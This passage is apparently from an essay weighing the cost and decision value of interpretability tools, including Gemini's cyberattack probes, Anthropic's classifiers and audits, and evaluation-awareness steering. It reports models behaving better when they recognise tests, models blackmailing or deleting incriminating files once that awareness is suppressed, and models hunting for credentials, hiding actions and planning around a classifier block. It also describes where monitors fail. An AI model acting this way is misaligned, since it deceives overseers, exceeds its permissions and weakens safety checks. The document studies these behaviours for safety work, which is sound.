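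Developing the probe was cheap, but no cheaper than developing the alternative, so the probe saves money almost entirely by costing less to use. Training a probe took up to two hours on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning a monitor with 8 billion parameters took about two hours on a faster one. Storing the 414 gigabytes of activations cost less than 10 dollars a month. Computing for the whole project, including failed experiments, cost about 7,000 dollars.

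### Gemini and very long prompts

Google has put probes into the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. The researchers trained probes on 3,175 short and medium-length examples, and cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. They then tested the probes on data unlike the training data, including prompts with an attack hidden among whole code repositories. Ordinary prompts of this kind averaged over 900,000 tokens.

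The table gives the share of attacks each method missed. "Rewritten" attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Method | Short | Long | Several turns | Rewritten | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 6.2% |
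| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 36% | 2.4% |
| Probe using short windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 2.0% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If a harmful request has 200 tokens that score +10 each, and it appears alongside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but so many irrelevant tokens still outweigh the few that matter.

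Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of a falsely high score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain at least one about 59% of the time. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which kept false alarms on long prompts to 1.2%.

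Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would take up about 15 gigabytes in a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, and Google's activations did not fit in its processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, and an automated search tried about 2,500 designs, so the factor of 22 mattered more than it might have for a single probe, which is cheap to train.

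Sending Flash only the queries the probe was unsure about gave a lower weighted error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The probes are also still weak against rewritten attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

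### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which attackers had more opportunity to adapt. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

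| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Refused traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses a linear probe to monitor every conversation as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. The probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the final score for that traffic combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic for a month.

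Computing reportedly fell by a factor of about 40 compared with the single classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of that. A newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut the computing for that step to a third, from 150 to about 50. Running the newer classifier on only 5.5% of traffic brings the figure to 2.75, close to the measured 3.5. The probe therefore reduced computing by a factor of about 14, from about 50 to 3.5.

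The system with two language models shows why the first stage, which reads all traffic, has to cost so little. Its small model costs about a third as much to run as the larger classifier, which reads only about 10% of traffic. The total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic, and the small model accounts for more than three quarters of that total. Replacing the small model with a probe reduces the total to about 0.055, which is about one eighth of the two-model system's cost.

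Cunningham and colleagues describe the system with the probe as the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is too few to show this. At the rate found for the two language models, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7. The evidence does suggest that the system with the probe is roughly as robust as the two language models, for an eighth of the compute. It is slightly worse for users, because it refuses about 500 requests in a million instead of 360.

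On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small language model's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier therefore worked better than combining the two language models, even though the probe uses far less compute. The probe and the larger classifier were not fully independent, so multiplying their catch rates would give only an approximation.

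### Dictionaries and activation readers

Sparse autoencoders cost far more to train than probes. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the project used over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the project used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. That is over 50,000 times as much storage as McKenzie and colleagues used, and at the price they paid, it could cost up to half a million dollars a month.

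OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes another large dictionary, with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Covering several layers with one dictionary takes even more computation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a naive implementation needs four times as much computation for twice as many layers, because the computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Specialised software reduced this to roughly twice as much.

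When a dictionary is published, the compute used to train it is shared across everyone who uses it. A researcher who downloads one only has to run it, but this still takes more compute than a probe, because each feature needs a calculation like a linear probe's. Running a dictionary of 256,000 features for Gemma 3 27B takes about 2.8 billion operations per token, or 5% of what the model itself needs. Someone who has already found a useful feature can calculate that one alone, with no more compute than a probe.

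Interpreting the features also takes people's time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. If 50 features are active at each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations. Researchers at Anthropic tried averaging the activations over the whole reply first, which would leave 50 to interpret. A language model used as a judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the reply 77% of the time. But averaging lost detail. When the model had to use the features to pick out the right reply from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features, compared with 95% with features at each token.

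Activation readers vary widely in cost. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 hours on a single high-end processor, and the one for Llama-3.3-70B took the equivalent of 90 hours on a somewhat better processor. At an assumed 3 dollars an hour, training would cost 30 dollars for the first and 270 dollars for the second, not counting the work of preparing about a million training examples.

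Natural-language autoencoders take more compute to train and use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training them requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and that describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts or large-scale monitoring. Examining 20 positions in one puzzling conversation would take only 6,000 tokens, which is practical.

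### When the model changes

A probe depends on one model's activations, whereas a classifier that reads text can check any model's output. Anthropic's researchers did much of their analysis on Claude Sonnet 4 and needed a new probe for Sonnet 4.5. Training a new probe is a small job if the labelled data still applies, but replacing a dictionary can mean repeating both the training and the interpretation.

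Tools carry over more easily between versions of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues used their activation oracles on fine-tuned versions of the original models without training the oracles further. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries for Gemma's base models to work on the chat versions, which was faster than training new ones from scratch.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to reuse a dictionary across unrelated models. They train it on four models together, label its features once, and then fit only a linear translation for each new model. With this translation, the dictionary failed to account for 59% and 73% of the variation in activations for new models from the Mistral and Qwen families, compared with 31% to 53% for the original four models.

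Wu and Che therefore train a second dictionary on whatever the shared one leaves unexplained, and its features have to be interpreted anew. They planted hidden objectives in the new models and found them in this second dictionary. The labels that carried over gave a common basis for comparing models, but finding the planted objectives still took new work on each model. Each reading also takes extra computation, because all four original models have to run on the same text.

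### The cost of misplaced confidence

If people drop other precautions because of a wrong analysis, the harm can outweigh everything spent on building it. This harm doesn't appear in any count of operations, and its size depends on the decision at stake. But a team can at least estimate how likely it is to be misled. If Google had tested its linear probe only on short prompts, for example, it would not have known that the probe misses nearly all attacks in long ones.

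Such tests are harder for activation readers, because nobody has a list of what an activation really contains. Natural-language autoencoders begin their training with another model's guesses about what the target model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements, the resulting reader rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the descriptions are true.

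Anthropic advises reading an activation reader's descriptions for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and its researchers try to confirm a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it. An estimate of the resources needed to use an activation reader should include these checks. A description may take seconds to produce, but testing it can take a researcher days of experiments, even if it turns out to be false.

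## Would the result change a safety decision?

The sixth standard is whether an analysis could change a decision, such as whether to release a model, delay it or change its training. Even an accurate, cheap analysis that is better than every alternative can be useless to a company that would release its model whatever the analysis found. Anthropic has published more evidence about this than most developers, in documents that accompany its Claude models. Analysis of the models' internals has influenced how the company trains and tests them, but it did not stop a release in any of the cases below.

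### The value of a test

Decision theory measures the usefulness of a test by its value of information. Suppose someone has to choose an action $a$ with an uncertain loss $L(a)$, and can first run a test with result $r$. The test is worth

$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)] - \mathbb{E}_r\left[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a) \mid r]\right].$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice without the test. The second is the expected loss when the person sees the result and then makes the best choice. If the same action is best after every possible result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing.

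Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw causes a loss of 100, and delaying it causes a loss of 10 whether or not it has the flaw. Without a test, the company should release, because the expected loss is 5 for releasing and 10 for delaying. Releasing is better whenever the chance of a flaw is below 10%.

Now suppose a white-box test detects 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. An alarm increases the chance of a flaw to about 30%, so the company should delay. Without an alarm the chance falls to about 1%, and it should release. The expected loss is then

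$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 100 + (0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1) \times 10 = 2.35.$$

The white-box test reduces the loss by 2.65, before counting the cost of running it. A black-box test that detects 70% of flawed models, with the same false alarm rate, reduces the loss by 2.2, to 2.8. The white-box test therefore reduces the loss by 0.45 more than the black-box test, so it isn't worth using if it costs over 0.45 more to run.

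With these numbers, running both tests is no better than running the white-box test alone, even if their errors are independent. When only the white-box test raises an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 12% and the company should delay. When only the black-box test does, the chance is 7.6% and the company should release. The company would follow the white-box test every time, so the black-box result never affects the decision.

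That changes if the company has another option. Suppose it can investigate, which adds 2 to its loss, find out for certain whether the model is flawed, and delay only if it is. The table shows the expected loss when the company makes the best choice after each result.

| Tests | Release or delay | Release, investigate or delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Black-box | 2.80 | 2.11 |
| White-box | 2.35 | 1.67 |
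| Both, independent errors | 2.35 | 1.23 |

If the company runs both tests and investigates after any alarm, it misses a flaw only when both tests miss it. Assuming the tests miss flaws independently, this happens for $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of flawed models. Adding the white-box test to the black-box one now gains 0.88, twice as much as replacing the black-box test with it. Most of this extra gain would disappear if the two tests made the same mistakes.

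The test's value also depends on what the company believed beforehand. If it thought the chance of a flaw was only 1%, an alarm from the white-box test would raise that to 7.5%, and a company that can only release or delay should still release. If it thought the chance was 20%, it would delay by default, but a result with no alarm would lower the chance to about 5% and justify a release. So a reassuring result can also change a decision, and a test can be worth running even if the result it gives turns out not to change the decision.

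Nobody knows these numbers well. Detection rates come mostly from audits with planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to find than natural flaws. The calculation is still useful because, to do it, a company must state which result would lead it to act differently. Production probes are easier to assess, because each conversation they flag involves a small decision and the company can count the mistakes.

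### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, invented situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. For example, a model acting as a company's assistant might find it could delete evidence of its own misconduct without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did not misbehave on any of 100 such prompts, but in more than 80% of its answers it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rates of deception.

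Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, describes an attempt to measure the effect by steering. The researchers compared sparse autoencoder features in an early version of the model and the final one, and found that on tests of misconduct, features for things like "fake or suspicious content" had become more active during training. They chose four of these features, six others that seemed related, and four vectors made from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. They then reran the tests, suppressing each of the 14 in turn at every token.

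Suppressing any of them made Sonnet 4.5 write less often that it was in a test. With the most effective ones, the rate of misconduct on the honeypots rose from zero to 8–9%. With most of the others it was between 1% and 5%, or still zero. Two further tests gave weaker results or none:

| Test | Mentions a test | Misconduct, normal | Misconduct, awareness suppressed | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
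|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The main control suppressed ten random sparse autoencoder features with the same strength as the ten selected features. This reduced mentions of a test by a smaller amount and produced no misconduct, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in just any direction. A classifier also removed garbled answers. However, the control didn't match the strengths of the four vectors made from prompts.

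Anthropic considered two other explanations. The vectors might combine evaluation awareness with something like ethical behaviour, although neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features mention ethics. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files, but with one vector suppressed it deleted them without the written deliberation that usually accompanies such misconduct.

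To check whether the features matter without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the variation in behaviour. The result could also occur without deliberate deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

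The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, at strengths the researchers chose to make the effects visible, and a model with a suppressed feature may not behave like one in a real situation, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate of Sonnet 4.5's real rate of misconduct. The experiment shows that the perfect score depended partly on evaluation awareness, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use. A later Anthropic experiment supports the finding about evaluation awareness with another method. The Russian-language news site The Insider reports in *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* that Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it, but sometimes did after researchers suppressed the concepts "fake" and "fictional".

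### What the audit changed

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems available. The relevant comparison was with models people were already using, and the steering results were consistent with the decision to release. Even with evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4, and far less often on the sabotage test. If suppression had raised the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots to 40%, the case for release would have been much weaker. The audit could therefore have been worth running before its result was known, but Anthropic's account of the experiment didn't give a rate that would have led it to delay.

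The audit did change how much weight a score of zero deserved. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing. When it trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, it removed some parts of the process that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. This only partly worked, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that awareness still rose steadily during reinforcement learning. It's unclear how much the white-box results contributed to these decisions, since Sonnet 4.5's answers already showed that it often recognised the tests, though not whether this affected its behaviour.

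### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic tied a white-box test to a decision in advance for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card describes a new rule that staff could not use it as an agent in internal tools until it had passed 24 hours of testing. Anthropic ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including a behavioural audit with evaluation awareness suppressed. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and its research leaders allowed internal use to begin.

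The tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which staff discovered later by monitoring the model as it worked. For example, earlier versions had searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic attributes the failure to the short testing period, the small group of testers and the difficulty of simulating long tasks. Steering the model to suppress its evaluation awareness can't make up for these limits. If a scenario never gives the model a reason to look for credentials, steering won't reveal that it would look for them in other situations.

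The clearest change to a decision came during training. Anthropic selected sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged training transcripts in which any of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out harmless ones, such as fiction about the concept, and people read the most concerning. In one transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Rewarding this behaviour might teach a model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding.

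Anthropic writes that it sometimes fixed training problems it had noticed through the features, so internal evidence did change what the company did. But another part of the assessment used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise and check the text of several hundred thousand training transcripts. A careful reader of the text could have noticed the missing deletion tool, for example. It's hard to say what the features added without knowing how many problems only they revealed.

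In other cases, the internal evidence mostly supported conclusions that Anthropic had other grounds for. White-box analysis indicated that Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. Anthropic judged this low enough, together with its other evidence, to trust its understanding of the model's behaviour, but it had no comparison figure because it had not applied the method to earlier models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

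Internal evidence also affected how Anthropic described misconduct. When earlier versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic similarly concludes that Claude Mythos 5 represents some reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. But different tools can give conflicting results. In one episode, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violation and secrecy became active, but an activation reader's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic warned outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could do irreversible harm, and that warning would be just as necessary under either interpretation.

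In 2026, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to models' behaviour in incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the rating stayed at "low" for the next version, and interpretability was one of several sources of evidence, along with monitoring of training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outsiders.

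Anthropic's argument is structured so that one source of evidence is unlikely to change its conclusion. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the overall assessment with eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and the alignment assessment, which includes the internal evidence, is one of four reasons for that claim. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2's greater abilities weakened some of the claims, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the remaining arguments sufficient.

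Supporting a safety decision with several arguments is sensible when any of them might be wrong. But if each is sufficient on its own, refuting one doesn't change the decision, so a test that bears on only one argument has almost no value. Evidence about evaluation awareness could matter more because it bears on several. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's concern that models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers think. Mowshowitz asks what results on the cybersecurity and biology tests would have changed Anthropic's mind, and the same question applies to evidence from the model's internals.

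### An awareness score without an effect

In the audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge rated the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant the awareness appeared to influence a choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed behaviour.

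The objection is strong, because the size of the effect can determine whether the behavioural tests are worth anything. Suppose evaluation awareness helps flawed models pass the imaginary black-box test, which then detects 20% of them instead of 70%. An alarm would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to only 9.5%, so a company that delays release when the chance reaches 10% would release the model whatever the test showed. But the 43% figure is also compatible with awareness affecting only the wording of the answers, in which case the test keeps its full value.

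An outsider produced a partial answer without access to the layers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, on a honeypot in which it often cheated. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, reduced cheating from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. They still give a direction and size for the effect, which the awareness score does not.

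A prompt is better suited to raising evaluation awareness than to lowering it, since a model told that a situation is real may still treat it as a test. A good reason to use steering to lower evaluation awareness is that it doesn't depend on the model accepting such a claim. The ideal study would use both methods on the same scenarios and check whether the results agree.

### A checklist for actionable findings

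The 2026 checklist by Orgad and colleagues turns the demand for useful results into six steps, and its companion page, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), explains each with examples:

1. Start from a specific problem instead of a method.
2. Identify who will use the finding, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
3. Propose a concrete action.
4. Carry out the action and show that it works.
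5. Use large models and realistic data.
6. Check that the method outperforms standard baselines such as prompting, works in other settings, has no broad side effects and gives its users explanations they can use.

Three of Anthropic's analyses meet the steps to different degrees:

| Step | Steering Sonnet 4.5 | Monitoring Mythos Preview's training | Awareness score for Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
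| Problem | Are the good scores due to awareness? | Which training episodes teach bad habits? | How common is awareness? |
| User | People who design tests | People who run training | People who interpret the audit |
| Action | Make tests more realistic | Fix faulty episodes | Unclear |
| Evidence that it works | For the steering effect, not for the better tests | Some problems fixed, benefit not quantified | None for a particular action |
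| Realism | Real model, invented scenarios | Real training data | Real model, simulated audits |
| Baseline | Random features | No direct comparison with text review | Earlier models' scores |

The training monitor does best because it led to specific repairs on real data, although it still lacks the comparison that the last step requires. Orgad and colleagues seem generous in placing the Sonnet 4.5 audit among the most actionable work and crediting it with a precise action and good evidence that it is useful. The audit measured the effect of suppression carefully, but "make tests more realistic" is not a precise action, and the steering experiment didn't test whether more realistic scenarios would give better information.

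The paper counts only decisions that people would not otherwise have made, so by its standard a reassuring audit achieves nothing if the release would have happened anyway. Under a value-of-information analysis, the audit still has value if a bad result would have stopped the release. The checklist includes a question about which decision a finding makes possible, but not one about which result would have led to a different decision. Writing down before the test which result would change the decision would also protect a company from explaining away a bad result afterwards.

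### Research that has no decision yet

Much interpretability research can't meet this standard because it is too early to say how anyone will use it. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful results. The field's history gives his argument some support. A 2021 paper described the perceptron layers in transformers as a kind of memory and proposed no practical use for the idea, but later researchers built on it to edit facts in models. The Sonnet 4.5 audit itself relied on sparse autoencoders, whose inventors could not have had that release in mind.

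Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect every study to be immediately useful. They want the field to keep track of which findings lead to action, but consider exploratory work necessary. They also share Marks's view that practical tests help basic research too, by exposing illusory findings. But a measure can easily become a requirement. If reviewers and funders score every paper for actionability, exploratory papers will score badly, even if Orgad and colleagues didn't intend that.

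The value of information applies to early research too, but the decision is further away. A study's value depends on how likely it is to lead to a tool that changes a decision, and on how much that tool would add to the alternatives. Nobody can estimate either precisely, and enthusiasts can always claim that the probability is high. But researchers can at least name the kind of decision they hope to inform, such as whether to trust a model's good behaviour in tests, and say what result would persuade them that their method won't help. A team about to release a model should be able to name the specific decision.

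## Why do researchers disagree about how strict the standards should be?

Researchers disagree about how much time to allow for work that has no known use yet, since the people doing it can always ask for more. Some would drop a project if it shows no promise within weeks. Others think this attitude would have prevented most great scientific discoveries. Both groups largely accept the same experimental results, such as the poor performance of sparse autoencoders as classifiers, but disagree about how to respond.

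### Simple methods first

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In their new approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as detecting whether a model is secretly working against its developers, and measure progress with a proxy task on current models. The team thinks networks have some prominent structure that people can read, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Partial knowledge of the readable structure had often been useful, but almost nobody had made progress on the tail.

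The team calls its rule of trying easy methods first "method minimalism". A researcher reads the model's written reasoning, changes the prompt or prefills an answer, and tries steering and probing, then moves to something more elaborate only if these fail. In the shutdown investigation, reading and prompting were enough. The team intends the rule to counter a liking for clever techniques, which it sees in itself as well as in others. Every extra component also adds code, settings to tune and potential bugs. But the team doesn't object to a complicated method that does better on an important task.

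The team still accepts curiosity-driven work, within limits. It advises researchers to explore a setting that seems important from several points of view, which usually excludes GPT-2 Small and model organisms, and to set a deadline in advance. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. If a serious search finds none, that counts against the project, though the team would allow one extension. The task can be as simple as correctly predicting the effect of an intervention.

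The team also accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs. It wants part of the field to continue this research, though its members disagree about how much there should be. Its main claim is that researchers currently do too much of it because they enjoy it. When asked whether too many researchers work on complete reverse-engineering, the team admits that this is hard to tell. Its rules are therefore advice for one additional researcher, and they would be too strict if everyone followed them.

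### Exploration first, tasks at the end

Google DeepMind's post describes the different approach of Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability researchers at Anthropic. Lindsey's team, which then had five people, starts from an interesting question, such as what makes up the "assistant" character that a chat model plays. The researchers try features, probes, steering and prefilled answers in whatever order seems promising until they understand what is going on. They often then apply the insight to a practical task. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of concentrating on them too early.

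Google DeepMind's leading example of pragmatic interpretability is the evaluation-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came from Lindsey's team. So the two groups evidently agree on what a good result looks like, but they disagree about when to start testing for one. Google DeepMind's researchers think Lindsey's team has been unusually successful at exploring and can work well with fewer restrictions, but they doubt that many of their own readers can.

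A year later, the two groups had moved closer together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term plan to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent incidents have increased demand for this work, because investigating them often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

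The team's standard for choosing projects is that the research should help someone within 18 months, which is much stricter than its earlier plan implied. That is still far longer than a two-week check, which tests only whether a direction looks promising. Alongside the applied work, the team continues to do basic science, studying how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

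### A defence of the field, and a dismissal

Christopher Potts of Stanford University worries more about researchers giving up too soon. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he lists improvements that interpretability has led to, in response to people who think there are none. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for attributing an image classifier's decisions to parts of the image and used it to build a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for models that aren't transformers. Studying how transformers represent each token's position led to methods that work on much longer texts.

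These are real improvements, but the list depends on a broad definition of interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis guided by intuition, and under this definition hardly any advance in AI could have happened without interpretability. The examples also provide little evidence about whether a particular method did better than its alternatives, which Marks's fair fights would test. Potts reminds discouraged colleagues that number theory and neural networks once seemed irrelevant too, but these examples leave out the obscure fields that stayed obscure.

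Potts is much less confident about interpretability's value for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody needed to find a circuit. In August 2025, shortly before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Potts had no safety success story for interpretability. To estimate a model's risks in the near term, Potts would have relied on large teams of people and AIs attacking it, while also investing seriously in interpretability for when such testing starts to fail.

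Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has been sceptical for longer. Commenting on Google DeepMind's post, Hendrycks recalled leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Hendrycks also blamed the field's culture, saying that admiration for a few leading figures helped keep one approach dominant for years.

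Some later results support Hendrycks. Dictionaries lost practical comparisons and were also inconsistent. Astral Codex Ten notes that different teams mapping the same model got different maps. But Hendrycks is criticising mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network works. Probes have been useful without explaining much, so someone can fully share these doubts and still think an intermediate-layer analysis is worth doing.

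Potts describes a more general argument for doubt, that faithful explanations become more complicated as models do, until they are too complicated to be useful. Potts replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and can inspect every part. This shows that the problem is worth attempting, but people didn't design what a network learned, even though they can measure everything in it, and an explanation may still be too long for a person to use.

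### Can anyone plan a discovery?

Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to asking researchers how their work will have an impact. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. If they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years, they might never have found their theories. The commenter thinks that much of AI safety research now aims only at small reductions in risk, and that people who start their careers this way may never learn that they could aim for a deeper understanding of intelligence.

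Others replied that nearly all progress comes from small steps. One was content not to "solve" alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) if modest methods could make disaster much less likely. A different reply was that open-ended curiosity also drove the progress in AI that people now worry about. The original commenter answered that deep learning had succeeded by setting aside the attempt to understand intelligence and optimising measurable scores instead. The commenter saw this history as a reason to avoid what pragmatic interpretability recommends, but admitted that it is easy to explain history in a way that fits one's own theory.

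Newton and Darwin are similarly weak evidence, because they are famous for succeeding, and nobody remembers the people who followed their curiosity for as long and found nothing. Google DeepMind's researchers make a better point, that the difficulty is knowing which ideas deserve persistence. A two-week check makes continuing a deliberate decision, though it doesn't solve that problem.

### Are neurons already clean?

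In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that divided the field. It challenges the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, which is that single neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts that rarely appear together share the same neurons. If so, which concepts share a neuron is almost arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study anything. Cammarata helped establish this view and now thinks it was mostly wrong.

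The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image model, and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before asking what they might have in common, and almost immediately saw a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Someone who thought the neuron detected only cats and cars would not have predicted its response to flames.

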